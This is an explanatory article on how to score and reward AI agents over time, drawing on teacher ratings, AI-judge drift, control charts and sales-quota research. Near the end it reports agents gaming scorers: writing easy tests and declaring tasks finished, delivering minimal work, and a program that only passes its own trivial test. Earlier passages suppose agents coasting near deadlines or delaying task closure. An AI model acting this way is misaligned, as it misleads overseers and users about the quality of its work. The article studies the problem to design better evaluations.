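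That improvement is about what averaging independent errors should produce. Suppose the rating is wrong whenever its error exceeds a fixed margin in one direction. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 35 per cent error rate implies a margin of 0.39 standard deviations. Averaging three years of data divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{3}$, so the same margin becomes 0.67 standard deviations and the error rate falls to 25 per cent. By the same calculation, ten years of data would still leave an error rate of about 11 per cent.

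More pupils in each class can't fully replace more years. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, give the reliability of a teacher's average over $t$ years, with one class of $m$ pupils a year, as

$$\frac{\sigma^2_\mu}{\sigma^2_\mu + (\sigma^2_\theta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon/m)/t}$$

Here $\sigma^2_\mu$ is the variance in teacher quality, $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ is the variance from individual pupils and $\sigma^2_\theta$ is the variance from events that affect a whole class, such as a disruptive pupil. A larger class reduces only the pupil term, but averaging over more years also reduces the class term.

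AI judges can have a daily version of this problem. Scale AI reports that results from identical evaluations with AI judges differed by as much as 10 to 15 per cent from one day to the next. It blames changes that providers make to their models and the way they process requests in batches. Suppose the support agent's judge has a daily error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the other errors in a daily mean of 50 scores have a variance of 0.08. The total variance for one day is 0.17. Collecting 200 scores that day instead lowers it to 0.11, but spreading the 200 scores evenly over four days lowers it to about 0.04.

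Scale AI cut the variance by at least half by averaging the scores of three judges with differently worded prompts. That figure is plausible, since averaging would cut the variance by two-thirds if the judges' errors were independent.

The teacher formula assumes that a teacher's quality stays fixed, but it changes. Chetty and colleagues analysed about 18 million test scores from one large school district. In elementary school maths, the correlation between a teacher's results in different years was 0.43 for consecutive years and 0.25 for years seven apart, and it stayed roughly level after that. They therefore gave recent years more weight when predicting a teacher's results. Adding older data to an average reduces chance error, but older results are weaker evidence of the teacher's current quality.

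### The best window when quality drifts

The same conflict determines the best window for the support agent. Suppose the operator estimates the agent's quality today by averaging its scores from the last $W$ days, with $n$ scores a day. Each score varies independently around the agent's quality at the time, with variance $s^2$, because tasks differ and the judge is inconsistent. Averaging $nW$ scores reduces this variance to $s^2/(nW)$.

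Suppose also that the agent's quality moves up or down at random, with a variance of $q$ a day, as the operator edits prompts, the provider updates the model and customers bring new problems. A change that happened $u$ days ago affects only the scores since then. A share $u/W$ of the window reflects the change, and the mean misses the remaining $1-u/W$. Its contribution to the error variance is therefore $q(1-u/W)^2$. Over the whole window, $(1-u/W)^2$ averages one-third, so $W$ days of drift contribute $qW/3$. The total is

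$$\frac{s^2}{nW} + \frac{qW}{3}$$

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

$$W = \sqrt{\frac{3s^2}{nq}}$$

Suppose the support agent completes 50 tasks a day and its scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that $q$ is 0.01, so the agent's quality typically moves by 0.1 points in a day and 0.55 in a month. The best window is then $\sqrt{12/0.5}$, or about 5 days. The last column of the table adds a shared judge error with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

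| Window | Variance from independent error | Variance from drift | Typical error in points | With shared judge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.080 | 0.003 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 5 days | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 10 days | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 30 days | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Without shared error, the mean of the past month's 1,500 scores is a slightly worse guide to today's quality than the mean of today's 50. The exact window length matters little near the optimum, since any window from three to eight days gives an error of about 0.19 or less. The number of tasks per day matters more, and an agent that completed only 5 a day would need a window of about 15 days.

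The formula applies to decisions about the agent as it is now, such as whether to replace it. If the operator wants to pay a bonus for the whole month's work, the monthly mean is the right target and drift within the month isn't an error. The formula also assumes that quality is as likely to fall as to rise. If the agent improves steadily by 0.05 points a day, a 30-day mean will be about 0.75 points below its current quality.

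Shared judge error has a variance of 0.16, which is 83 per cent of the total at the five-day window. It is the same at every window length, so it doesn't change which window is best, but it makes the choice much less important. Replacing the monthly mean with the five-day mean lowers the typical error from 0.51 to 0.44. The operator could gain more by having people score 100 of the same tasks and correcting the judge by the average difference. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this estimates the judge's offset to within about 0.15 points and lowers the typical error to about 0.24. This assumes the human scores are correct on average.

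If an agent's true quality is 0.3 points above a pass mark, a five-day mean would wrongly fail it about 5 per cent of the time without shared error and 25 per cent of the time with it. The second rate is the same as for teachers with three years of data.

### A stricter reviewer hides an agent's progress

A shared error cancels when the operator only wants to know whether the agent has improved, provided the judges stay the same. *Reliability of AI Agents*, an October working paper by Zhang and Esposito (2026), describes a case where the reviewers changed. The AI agent, Zara, conducts tens of thousands of live job interviews a week by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight, using a checklist with nine areas, including latency, speech pacing and conversation structure. Zhang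 and Esposito averaged the nine results into an index and measured it in standard deviations.

Zara didn't appear to be improving in the raw scores, which had a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month. But Reviewer A scored the batches alone until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and began scoring about half of each batch. In the batches they shared, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Between 9 May and 10 August, Zara's score adjusted for reviewer rose by 0.48, but B's growing share of the work lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13.

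Because both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could estimate the difference in severity within each batch and remove it. They then smoothed the results over time. On Reviewer A's scale, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, gave a similar monthly trend (0.124 against 0.102). Differences between batches explained 1.4 per cent of the variance in individual scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2 per cent.

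A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because reviewer B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than reviewer A but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, and flagged fewer critical failures. The reviewers disagreed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed on events such as a frozen video.

The mix of candidates also changed during the study, so Zara may not have caused all of the rise. For example, software roles went from 17 to 27 per cent of interviews between March and May. Complaints offer some independent evidence, as support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month from May to September relative to tickets about technical problems.

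Zhang and Esposito say that firms should treat each version of an AI judge as a separate rater. Their evidence comes from people, so applying it to AI judges is an inference, but the German benchmark *MÖVE* found that AI judges differ in severity. Suppose the support agent's operator switches to a new judge version that scores half a point lower. The five-day mean falls by 0.1 points a day for five days and then levels off, which looks like a gradual decline in the agent.

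To correct for a switch between judge versions, the operator can have both versions score the same tasks. For human reviewers, Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two people and keeping at least one person on every batch. This is easier with AI judges because a new version can rescore stored tasks from before the switch. If the differences between the two versions' scores for the same task have a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 stored tasks are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.1 points. The operator should check each criterion separately, since a new version may be stricter on some and more lenient on others.

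### How long a batch of scores stays useful

Zara's quality also moved when the firm's records showed no new release. Zhang and Esposito estimated this unexplained movement at 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week. If $P_0$ is the variance of the estimate just after the last batch and $q$ is now the drift variance per week, the uncertainty after $t$ weeks has variance $P_0 + qt$. It reaches the size of a change $D$ after

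$$t = \frac{D^2 - P_0}{q}$$

They used 0.20 standard deviations for $D$, the largest change they observed around a release. With $q$ at $0.086^2$, or about 0.0074, and $P_0$ at about 0.003, the result is five weeks. After that long without a new batch, the firm could no longer tell whether a change of size $D$ had happened.

The range around that estimate is wide, from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches contain little information about drift. The formula also assumes gradual change, whereas Zara changed mostly in jumps. After Zhang and Esposito accounted for the releases and one unexplained jump in late May, they could detect no remaining drift in the index. Five weeks is therefore a rough guide for one agent, and other operators would need to estimate the drift in their own agents.

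The paper also derives how often a firm should collect a new batch. If a batch costs $c$ and the firm collects one every $h$ weeks, evaluation costs $c/h$ a week. Waiting has a cost too, because the firm acts on an outdated estimate. Drift adds a variance of $qh$ by the end of the interval, or $qh/2$ on average, and each unit of variance costs the firm $\kappa$ a week in worse decisions. If the error in the batch itself is small, the total weekly cost is lowest at

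$$h = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

Zhang and Esposito couldn't calculate this for Zara because they didn't have the costs. For the support agent, suppose a human review costs \$500, $\kappa$ is \$2,000 and $q$ is 0.07 a week. The best interval is then about 19 days. If an AI judge could produce an equally good batch for \$5, that would fall to just under two days. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the review's cost, so a review that costs a hundredth as much is worth doing only ten times as often.

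This spending is worthwhile only if the firm can act on the results. micro1 received new scores about every two weeks but changed the production agent only three times in five months.

### What a long mean hides

Zara's index also did not reflect a rise in critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session. After a release on 12 April, the index rose 0.20 standard deviations while the rate of these failures rose 4.7 percentage points. The smoothed failure rate climbed from 2.8 per cent in late March to 6.3 per cent in early May, then fell to 2.5 per cent by 10 August. Someone comparing only the first and last figures would have missed the peak. Some of these failures may have been faults in the recordings, since the firm later found a bug that overwrote video when a candidate reconnected.

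The support agent's mean would hide such failures too. Suppose one task in 250 goes badly wrong and scores 0 instead of 8. That lowers the mean by 0.032 points, far less than the typical error of 0.18 in the five-day mean. If the failure rate doubled, the mean would fall by another 0.032. The operator would do better to count severe failures separately, because the same doubling would raise that count from 6 a month to 12.

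Estimating the rate of rare failures requires a longer window than estimating the mean score. After a day of 50 tasks without a severe failure, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 6 per cent. After a month of 1,500 tasks without one, that upper limit falls to 0.2 per cent. micro1's summary for late August showed no critical failures, but it covered only 35 recordings. If the true rate were 8 per cent, about one batch of that size in twenty would still contain no critical failures.

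A checklist can also miss a problem. When micro1 tested experimental changes on a separate version of Zara, the reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the index hardly moved. Changing the averaging window would not have revealed the problem, because the nine areas didn't cover it. The reviewers caught it because the form also included an overall score.

A long mean is also slow to show sudden changes. If the support agent's quality drops by a full point overnight, the 30-day mean falls by only 0.17 points in the first five days. The daily mean shows the full drop at once, but with more noise.

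### Weighted averages and control charts

Instead of dropping old scores at a fixed age, an operator can reduce their weight gradually. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) updates the previous estimate with each new daily mean:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)z_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ is today's mean, $z_t$ is the new average and $\lambda$ is the weight on today's mean. With $\lambda = 0.3$, today's mean gets a weight of 30 per cent, yesterday's gets 21 per cent and the one before that gets about 15 per cent.

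If quality drifts at random, as the window formula assumes, an EWMA with the right $\lambda$ has the lowest average error of any weighting. For the support agent, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.3. It reduces the typical error only slightly, from 0.18 points with a plain five-day mean to 0.17, not counting shared error.

EWMAs are more useful for detecting change. Factories have long used control charts, which plot measurements over time and raise an alarm when one crosses a limit. The basic chart uses only the latest measurement to decide whether to raise an alarm. Roberts introduced the EWMA chart in 1959 and showed by simulation that it is good at detecting small shifts in the average, as Lucas and Saccucci recount in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*.

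Suppose the support agent has been steady and its daily means vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. A basic chart with limits at three standard deviations raises an alarm when a daily mean is 0.85 points from the usual level. If quality falls by half a point and stays there, each day has only an 11 per cent chance of triggering the alarm, so detection takes about nine days on average. An EWMA with $\lambda = 0.3$ varies less by chance, so its limits are only 0.36 points from the usual level. After the same fall, its expected value crosses the lower limit on the fourth day. The basic chart is more likely than the EWMA to catch a sudden drop of 1.5 points on the first day, with a 99 per cent chance of raising an alarm. The operator can run both charts on the same scores.

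A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations from a target and signals when the total passes a set limit. To detect a fall, the operator subtracts each daily mean from the target, subtracts a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. With an allowance of 0.25 points and an alarm at 1.1, a lasting half-point fall would add about 0.25 a day and trigger the alarm after about five days. A second running total detects rises. In a simulated example in JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, the average shifts at the 36th group of measurements and the CUSUM chart signals at the 43rd.

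Charts need limits that match the real variation in daily means. Limits based only on the noise in single scores would cause too many alarms if the judge also scores differently from day to day, or if Mondays bring harder requests. The operator can estimate the normal variation from several weeks in which neither the agent nor the judge changed. Even well-chosen limits produce some false alarms, about one a year for a basic chart with three-standard-deviation limits and independent, normally distributed daily means.

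An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The agent may have become worse, the judge may have become stricter, or the tasks may have become harder. To check the judge, the operator can have it rescore a fixed set of old tasks every day. If those scores drop at the same time as the agent's, the judge has probably changed. If they stay level, the operator can rerun the agent on a fixed set of requests to see whether the agent has changed or only the tasks.

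## Deciding when consequences follow, with evidence from pay and quota periods

After choosing how many scores to average, an operator must decide when the average has consequences. Suppose the support agent keeps its contract for another week if its mean over five days is at least 7.0, so its daily means must total at least 35. After four days at 7.6, it has 30.4 and needs only 4.6 on the fifth day. After four days at 5.9, it has 23.6 and needs 11.4, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 10. In both cases, an agent that knows its total has almost nothing to gain from good work on the fifth day.

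The threshold causes the problem. A threshold reward pays a fixed amount once the score reaches a mark, and nothing beyond that. A linear reward pays the same amount for every extra point, so a point earned on the fifth day is worth as much as one earned on the first, whatever happened in between.

Nearly all the evidence on how such rules change behaviour comes from people in sales and other paid work. It involves three intervals that are easy to confuse. The quota period is the time over which sales count towards one target, the evaluation frequency is how often the employer reports results, and the pay frequency is how often workers are paid. An operator can set these intervals separately, for example by scoring the support agent daily, applying the pass mark to each week's scores and renewing contracts monthly.

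### From monthly to daily quotas in Sweden

*The Effects of Quota Frequency* (Chung, Narayandas and Chang, 2021) provides the most direct test of a shorter quota period. It studied a Swedish retail chain that sold headphones, phone cases, small home appliances and similar goods, with about 350 salespeople in more than 80 stores. The chain paid a fixed salary plus a tiered commission of up to about 2 per cent, which depended on sales above a quota, according to ThinkSales' *More Frequent Sales Quotas Help Volume But Hurt Profits* (2018). In May 2015, it replaced monthly quotas with daily ones in all but five stores, which served as the control group.

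Daily quotas raised the productivity of the weakest quarter of salespeople by 11.7 per cent. Under the monthly quota, people who started badly tended to give up later in the month, and the daily quota gave them a new chance every morning. But the strongest quarter sold 8.1 per cent less, as they concentrated on cheap products and sold fewer expensive ones. The chain's profits fell.

Roberto (2017) cites larger gains from a summary of an earlier draft, which put the increase at 4.9 per cent overall and 18 per cent for the weakest quarter. The published figure of 11.7 per cent should replace the 18, and the published abstract reports opposite effects on weak and strong sellers rather than one overall gain. The published figures are still based on only a single month and a control group of five stores.

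Opposite effects like these can follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose the quota is either 100 sales a day or 2,000 over 20 working days, and each person's daily sales vary by chance with a standard deviation of 60.

| Salesperson | Chance of meeting a monthly quota | Chance of meeting a daily quota |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, averaging 85 a day | 13% | 40% |
| Strong, averaging 115 a day | 87% | 60% |

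Luck mostly averages out over a month, so the weak seller nearly always misses a monthly quota and the strong one nearly always meets it. A single day's sales depend much more on luck, so a daily quota gives the weak seller a target worth chasing on most days, but the strong seller often misses it. The earlier draft, *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance*, reported that strong sellers gave up more often early in the month under daily quotas.

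The move to cheap products probably has a related cause. Small items sell steadily, whereas an expensive sale can take most of a day and then fall through, which is risky for someone who has to reach a target by closing time. The draft also mentions one benefit of the change: customers returned fewer goods. A support agent that could choose its own tasks might respond similarly to a daily pass mark, by taking password resets and leaving difficult billing disputes.

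Chung, Kim and Park (2025), in *Time dependence and time preference*, later analysed sales at a Swedish electronics retailer before and after a change from monthly to daily quotas. Texas McCombs' *For Sales Quota Periods, One Size Doesn't Fit All* explains that managers wanted the change because, when good weather kept customers away in the first week, staff decided the month was lost and did the minimum for the rest of it. After the change, weak performers sold more, strong performers sold slightly less, and sales varied less. The retailer appears to be the same one, so this is further analysis of the same event and not an independent replication. The analysis adds that sales do not rise or fall steadily with the length of the quota period, so an employer can't predict the effect of weekly quotas from results for monthly and daily ones.

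### How the incentive changes before the deadline

*Effort or timing* (Steenburgh, 2008) gives an example of how a threshold changes effort as the deadline approaches. A salesperson can sell at most one machine a month and earns a bonus for selling two in a quarter. Harder work makes a sale more likely. Let $\theta$ be the probability of a sale that the salesperson aims for, and suppose that reaching it takes $\theta^2/2$ units of effort. If the bonus is worth 0.8 in the same units, the best choices are as follows.

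| Month | Sales so far | Best probability of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |

Under the threshold, the salesperson works either very hard or not at all in the third month. A commission on every sale would produce the same effort every month. If the employer set the commission so that expected pay stayed the same, the salesperson would sell an average of 1.10 machines a quarter instead of 1.08. In this example, the threshold makes effort much less even but hardly affects average sales.

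When scores vary by chance over several days, the effect of a threshold depends on how much a little extra effort changes the chance of reaching it. Suppose the support agent's true level is exactly 7.0 and its daily means vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.28, as in the control-chart example. On Monday morning, planning to do 0.1 points better that day raises the chance of passing the week by about 6 percentage points, because chance will also affect the next four days' scores. If the agent is exactly on course on Friday morning, the same improvement raises the chance by about 14 points.

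But the result may already be almost certain by then. Friday's work makes much difference only if the mean score for the first four days is between about 6.91 and 7.09. An agent that works to its usual standard on Friday is at least 90 per cent likely to fail if its mean is below that range, and to pass if it is above. An agent with a true level of 7.0 would fall outside the range by chance in about half of all weeks.

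Artz, Böke and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets*, found both effects in the daily sales of 511 employees at 43 European clothing stores. The retailer paid a monthly bonus of about 10 per cent of salary for reaching a sales target, which employees did in 43 per cent of months, and staff could follow their running totals. Artz and colleagues estimated each employee's chance of success from sales so far, and counted a target as still motivating if that chance was between 10 and 90 per cent. The share of targets that were still motivating fell from 65 per cent after 30 per cent of the month to 41 per cent after 60 per cent, and to 23 per cent after 90 per cent. When a target remained in reach, its effect on sales almost doubled between the 30 and 60 per cent points, and doubled again by the 90 per cent point.

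Artz and colleagues compared each employee with his or her own usual sales, because good salespeople may both come close to their targets and sell more at the end of the month. They also used the weather, which the staff can't control. Rain brings customers into the shops, and when a wet spell put a hopeless target back within reach, employees sold more in the remaining days. Monthly results also clustered just above the target and were scarce just below it.

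Intermediate targets can sustain people's effort through a long period. *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* found that quarterly bonuses helped weak salespeople stay on track to meet their annual quotas.

An operator can also change how often the pass mark applies without shortening the window. Suppose the operator compares the support agent's mean score over the latest five days with the pass mark every evening. After four days at 5.9, the agent can't pass the fifth check, but the fifth day's score also counts in the next four checks. If the agent scores 7.8 from then on, it passes on the seventh day. It therefore still has a reason to work on the fifth day, which it wouldn't have if each week were scored separately. The agent can still coast after an excellent day, because that day's score makes the next four checks easier to pass.

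### Moving sales from one period to another

Salespeople can also reach a quota by changing when they record a sale. A salesperson who is slightly short in December can press a customer to order before the new year. One who has already reached the quota, or has no chance of reaching it, can hold an order until January, when it will count towards a new quota. The company then pays more in bonuses without selling any more.

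Oyer looked for such timing games in 1998 by comparing company revenues over the financial year. Steenburgh reports that the incentive effect raised computer makers' revenue by 5.3 per cent at the end of the year and lowered it by 6.4 per cent at the start of the next. For makers of office machines, the rise was 4.3 per cent and the fall was 4.4 per cent. When the rise and fall are about equal, people seem to have moved sales between years without making more of them. But Oyer had no data on pay contracts or individual salespeople.

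Steenburgh studied 2,570 salespeople at a large American maker of office equipment between 1999 and 2001. They earned commission, a bonus for meeting the quota in each of the first three quarters, and another bonus for meeting the full-year quota. If they were moving orders from January into December, a good December would be followed by lower sales in January, whereas January sales would be normal if they were just working harder. To allow for customers' own buying habits, Steenburgh used the sales of independent dealers, who had no quarterly or annual quota.

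In the company averages, the fall in January revenue cancelled only 41 per cent of the rise in December. December was 77 per cent above normal and January 31 per cent below. Steenburgh got these figures by separating out March, June and September, which also had bonus deadlines and high sales. Counting those as normal months had put December only about 20 per cent above normal and January 29 per cent below, which seemed to support Oyer.

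Tracking individuals reduced that share to about 10 per cent. The table shows how a salesperson's monthly revenue differed from its normal level, which averaged about \$71,000, depending on how much of the annual quota they had sold by the end of November.

| Share of annual quota sold by end of November | Change in December | Change in January |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | +\$92,000 | −\$10,000 |
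| 92–100% | +\$59,000 | −\$11,000 |
| 67–92% | +\$81,000 | −\$11,000 |
| 33–67% | +\$49,000 | −\$1,000 |
| Up to 33% | +\$23,000 | −\$3,000 |
| None | −\$26,000 | −\$6,000 |

No single January change is statistically distinguishable from zero. Even at the pessimistic end of the 90 per cent interval, January's average fall would offset only about a fifth of December's rise.

The people in the top row, who had already earned the annual bonus, didn't relax. The company paid them an extra commission on everything above the annual quota, so they still had a reason to sell. Those with no sales at all seem to have given up, though the estimate is imprecise.

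Steenburgh suggests that customers prevented the timing games. They bought when their own budgets allowed, and a salesperson who asked them to wait could lose the order. Managers also met their staff at least monthly to discuss pending sales, which would make a delay easier to notice. An agent with more control over its records could more easily shift results from one period to another. For example, a support agent that decides when to mark a task as finished could leave Friday's worst cases open until Monday.

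Misra and Nair reached a less favourable conclusion about quotas after studying a contact lens manufacturer. Rigoglioso (2011) reports that they modelled each salesperson's behaviour, found that quotas led salespeople to postpone sales and effort, and helped the company design a plan without quotas. Revenue rose by 9 per cent, or about \$1 million a month, after the company introduced the plan at the start of 2009.

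These findings conflict less than they seem to. Steenburgh and Oyer disagree about what happens at the end of a period, and Steenburgh's individual records are the better evidence on that question. But Steenburgh compared deadline months with other months under the same plan. If salespeople work less hard in October because December is far away, December will look strong by comparison. Misra and Nair's company removed the quota, so its result also reflects how much the quota had reduced sales in the other months.

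### Changing the rule but keeping the period

Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) studied a change in how a reward was calculated, with no change to the period. A drug company in an emerging economy had paid its salespeople a quarterly bonus worth about 2.5 per cent of their quota for reaching it. From October 2008 it paid 8.33 per cent commission on all sales above 70 per cent of that quota. A salesperson who exactly met the old quota would earn the same under both plans, because 8.33 per cent of the last 30 per cent of the quota is 2.5 per cent of the whole. The new plan still had a threshold, but it was lower, and pay kept rising with sales above it.

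Sales productivity rose by about 24 per cent across 458 territories, with the largest gains among the weakest salespeople, and timing games became less pronounced. The company switched all territories together, so no group stayed on the old plan for comparison. Some of the rise may therefore have come from the drug market, which was growing quickly at the time.

The new plan also had a drawback. The salespeople visited both pharmacies, where they could book orders at once, and doctors, whose prescriptions helped the company later but brought no immediate sales. Under the old plan, salespeople who had reached the quota had nothing more to gain that quarter and spent time on the doctors. Commission gave them a reason to keep visiting pharmacies, so they neglected the doctors more. Kishore and colleagues see this as one reason why so many companies still use bonuses. For an AI agent, the same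 logic would make a linear reward risky where the judge misses part of the work, since the agent always gains from a higher score.

### When the money arrives

Pay dates affect people's work even when the target and the evaluation stay the same. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports a 13-month experiment with data-entry workers in India. The employer counted each worker's accurate entries every day and paid a fixed rate per entry. Everyone was paid weekly, but the researchers randomly assigned paydays, so some workers were at the start of their pay week while others were at the end. Workers produced 8 per cent more on payday than at the start of the pay week, as large an effect as a 24 per cent increase in the rate per entry.

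Ordinary impatience can't explain this, because the workers would have had to discount money by 4 per cent a day. Kaur and colleagues attribute it to self-control, because working hard is easier when the reward is close. On random days, they also offered workers a contract that let them choose a daily target and paid the usual rate if they reached it and half that rate if they fell short. This contract could never pay more than the standard one, yet workers chose a target 36 per cent of the time, and those who did produced about 6 per cent more.

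Cash can also affect work after it arrives. *Does Financial Strain Lower Productivity?* (Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2019) reports that Indian piece-rate workers produced 5.3 per cent more in the days after receiving their wages, and the poorer ones over 10 per cent more. The paper attributes this to relief from money worries, not to the incentive.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same |
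|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Quota period, from a month to a day | Reward for sales above a quota |
| Kishore and colleagues | Bonus replaced by commission above a lower quota | Quarterly period |
| Kaur and colleagues | Weekday on which pay arrived | Daily piece rates and weekly pay |

Only the first two changes altered what an extra sale was worth. An AI agent has no living expenses, and its training rarely discounts delayed rewards, so there is little reason to expect it to show a payday effect. The quota findings are more relevant because much of what they show follows from the arithmetic of the quota rule.

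### Why a linear reward leaves nothing to gain from timing

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, showed when a linear reward is optimal for an employer. In their model, the employer sees results but not effort, and the worker chooses how hard to work in each of many periods, knowing the results so far. The worker's aversion to risk, $r$, stays the same however much the worker has already earned.

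The argument starts in the last period. Let $w$ be the worker's earnings so far minus the cost of past effort, $s$ the pay for the last period and $c$ the cost of effort in it. The worker's utility is

$$-e^{-r(w+s-c)} = e^{-rw}\times\left(-e^{-r(s-c)}\right)$$

The past appears only in the factor $e^{-rw}$, which multiplies every option equally and so can't change which one is best. A worker who has had a good year therefore responds to an offer in the same way as one who has had a bad year. The employer faces the same problem with both, so the pay rule that is best for a single period is also best for the last period.

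In the second-to-last period, the worker knows the last period will be worth the same to them whatever happens now, so it gives them no reason to work more or less. The best rule is therefore the single-period rule again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the rule never changes and total pay is the sum of the separate payments, regardless of the order of good and bad periods.

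Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, point out that this result makes pay linear in the number of times each profit level occurs, but not necessarily in total profit. The rule could pay more for one period with a profit of 2 and one with 0 than for two periods with a profit of 1 each. For pay to depend only on the total, Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that time is continuous and that the employer sees only the running total. Hellwig and Schmidt find a similar result for many short periods, if the employer sees only the final total and the worker can secretly destroy some of the profit.

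Holmstrom and Milgrom explain their result partly by the worker's ability to exploit complicated pay rules. Hellwig and Schmidt reply that manipulation plays no part in much of the original proof, which relies on the fixed attitude to risk and the identical periods. Manipulation is still easy to illustrate. Suppose the support agent's daily means add up to 33 in one week and 37 in the next. With a weekly threshold of 35, it passes once. If it can move two points' worth of good results from the second week to the first, it passes twice without doing better work. A linear reward would be the same in both cases, because the total is still 70 points.

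A linear reward removes this gain under weaker conditions than the full theorem needs. The agent must value points equally regardless of when it earns them, and the operator must reward them at the same rate throughout. If the operator raises next month's target after a good month, for instance, the agent can gain by holding back even when the reward is linear above the target. An agent that maximises its expected total score satisfies the theorem's assumption about risk, because its past score doesn't affect what it prefers today.

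### When work in one period affects the next

The proof fails when today's effort changes tomorrow's opportunities, because the periods are no longer identical. This happens often in sales, since a customer who buys in March doesn't need to buy in April. In *On reporting frequency and intertemporal substitution effects*, Lukas (2017) studied a two-period model in which hard work in the first period lowers the chance of success in the second.

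Suppose that hard work raises the chance of success in the first period from 30 to 50 per cent. In the strongest version of the model, the chance of success in the second period is multiplied by the chance of failure in the first. If hard work in the second period would otherwise succeed 80 per cent of the time, its chance of success is 40 per cent if the worker also worked hard in the first period and 56 per cent if not. A large bonus for the second period then gives the worker a reason to do less in the first.

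Lukas compares reporting results after each of two periods with giving one combined report at the end. With a single report, the employer can't tell which period went well, but the worker must choose the second period's effort without knowing the first result and so has less information to exploit. When the chances of success are low, a single report is always cheaper for the employer. When the chances are high, it is cheaper if the first result is informative and the link between the periods is strong.

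Hiding the first result can be useful to the employer even when the periods are independent. Suppose hard work raises the chance of success from 30 to 50 per cent in each period and costs the worker $c$ each time. The employer can't fine the worker, so it has to offer bonuses that make hard work worthwhile. By Lukas's formulas, separate bonuses for each period leave the worker with an expected profit of $3c$ after the cost of effort. If the employer hides the first result and offers a single bonus for succeeding twice, the worker's expected profit falls to $1.125c$, which saves the employer $1.875c$.

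That single bonus is a threshold reward, and here it beats a linear one. The two findings are compatible because Lukas's worker is indifferent to risk, can't receive negative pay, and doesn't learn the first period's outcome before choosing the second period's effort. A worker who saw the first period fail would know the bonus was out of reach and give up. The saving in wages is irrelevant to most AI agents, but hiding the outcome still matters because a threshold causes coasting and giving up only if the agent knows its results so far.

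In customer support, one day's work can help or harm a later day's. A careful note in a customer's file can make later work easier, while a false promise can bring the customer back angry. A linear reward on the total score accounts for both effects if the agent cares equally about both days. For example, a false promise that gains 2 points on Monday and loses 3 on Thursday lowers the total by 1. But if the agent makes the promise on the last day before a contract decision, it gains the 2 points before the decision and loses the 3 in a later period that may not matter to it.

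### Whether an AI agent would behave like a salesperson

An AI agent can coast or give up in this way only if it sees or can infer its running score, its behaviour can depend on what it knows, and it has something to gain from doing less. People who do less save effort. An AI agent might save tokens if its developers penalised long answers, or save time for another goal. An agent with no such reason could do its best on Friday whatever its running score.

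Many deployments don't meet the first condition. If the support agent starts every conversation with an empty context and has no record of earlier scores, it can't know whether the week's result is already settled. But an agent with a memory may be able to estimate its average even if its scores are hidden. Suppose it guesses the score of each finished task with an independent error of 2 points on a 10-point scale, which is poor accuracy. After four days and 200 tasks, the error in its estimated average would be only about 0.14 points, so it would know fairly well whether it was on course.

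Some evidence suggests that agents adapt to what they think a scorer will accept. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that reasoned about which tests an evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy tests of their own, and declared the task finished as soon as those passed. Agents doing office work guessed what the user expected and delivered work that barely met that expectation, although they could have done much better. Fu distinguishes this from familiar reward hacking because the agents didn't tamper with the tests or exploit a fault in the scoring.

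Fu, a practitioner, reports that the problem tends to grow with more capable models and that forcing the agent to keep working reduces it considerably, but gives no counts. The cause is unclear, and stopping early could be a habit from training data, unrelated to a pass mark.

Fu also discusses work that connects the behaviour more closely to scoring. OpenAI and Apollo Research use the term "reward seeking" for how far a model forms beliefs about its scorer and acts on them. In a training run aimed purely at capability, the model increasingly did what it thought the scorer would reward, even when the user or developer wanted something else. In Google DeepMind's work on MONA, a training method, an agent had to write a program and a test for it. The agent learned to test only that an empty list produced an empty list, and then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. The program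 passed the agent's test but usually failed the hidden ones.

These cases are evidence that an agent's behaviour can depend on its beliefs about the scorer. But they all concern a threshold within one task, and none shows an agent easing off on Friday because it scored well from Monday to Thursday. The idea that agents would do this is still an inference from research on people.

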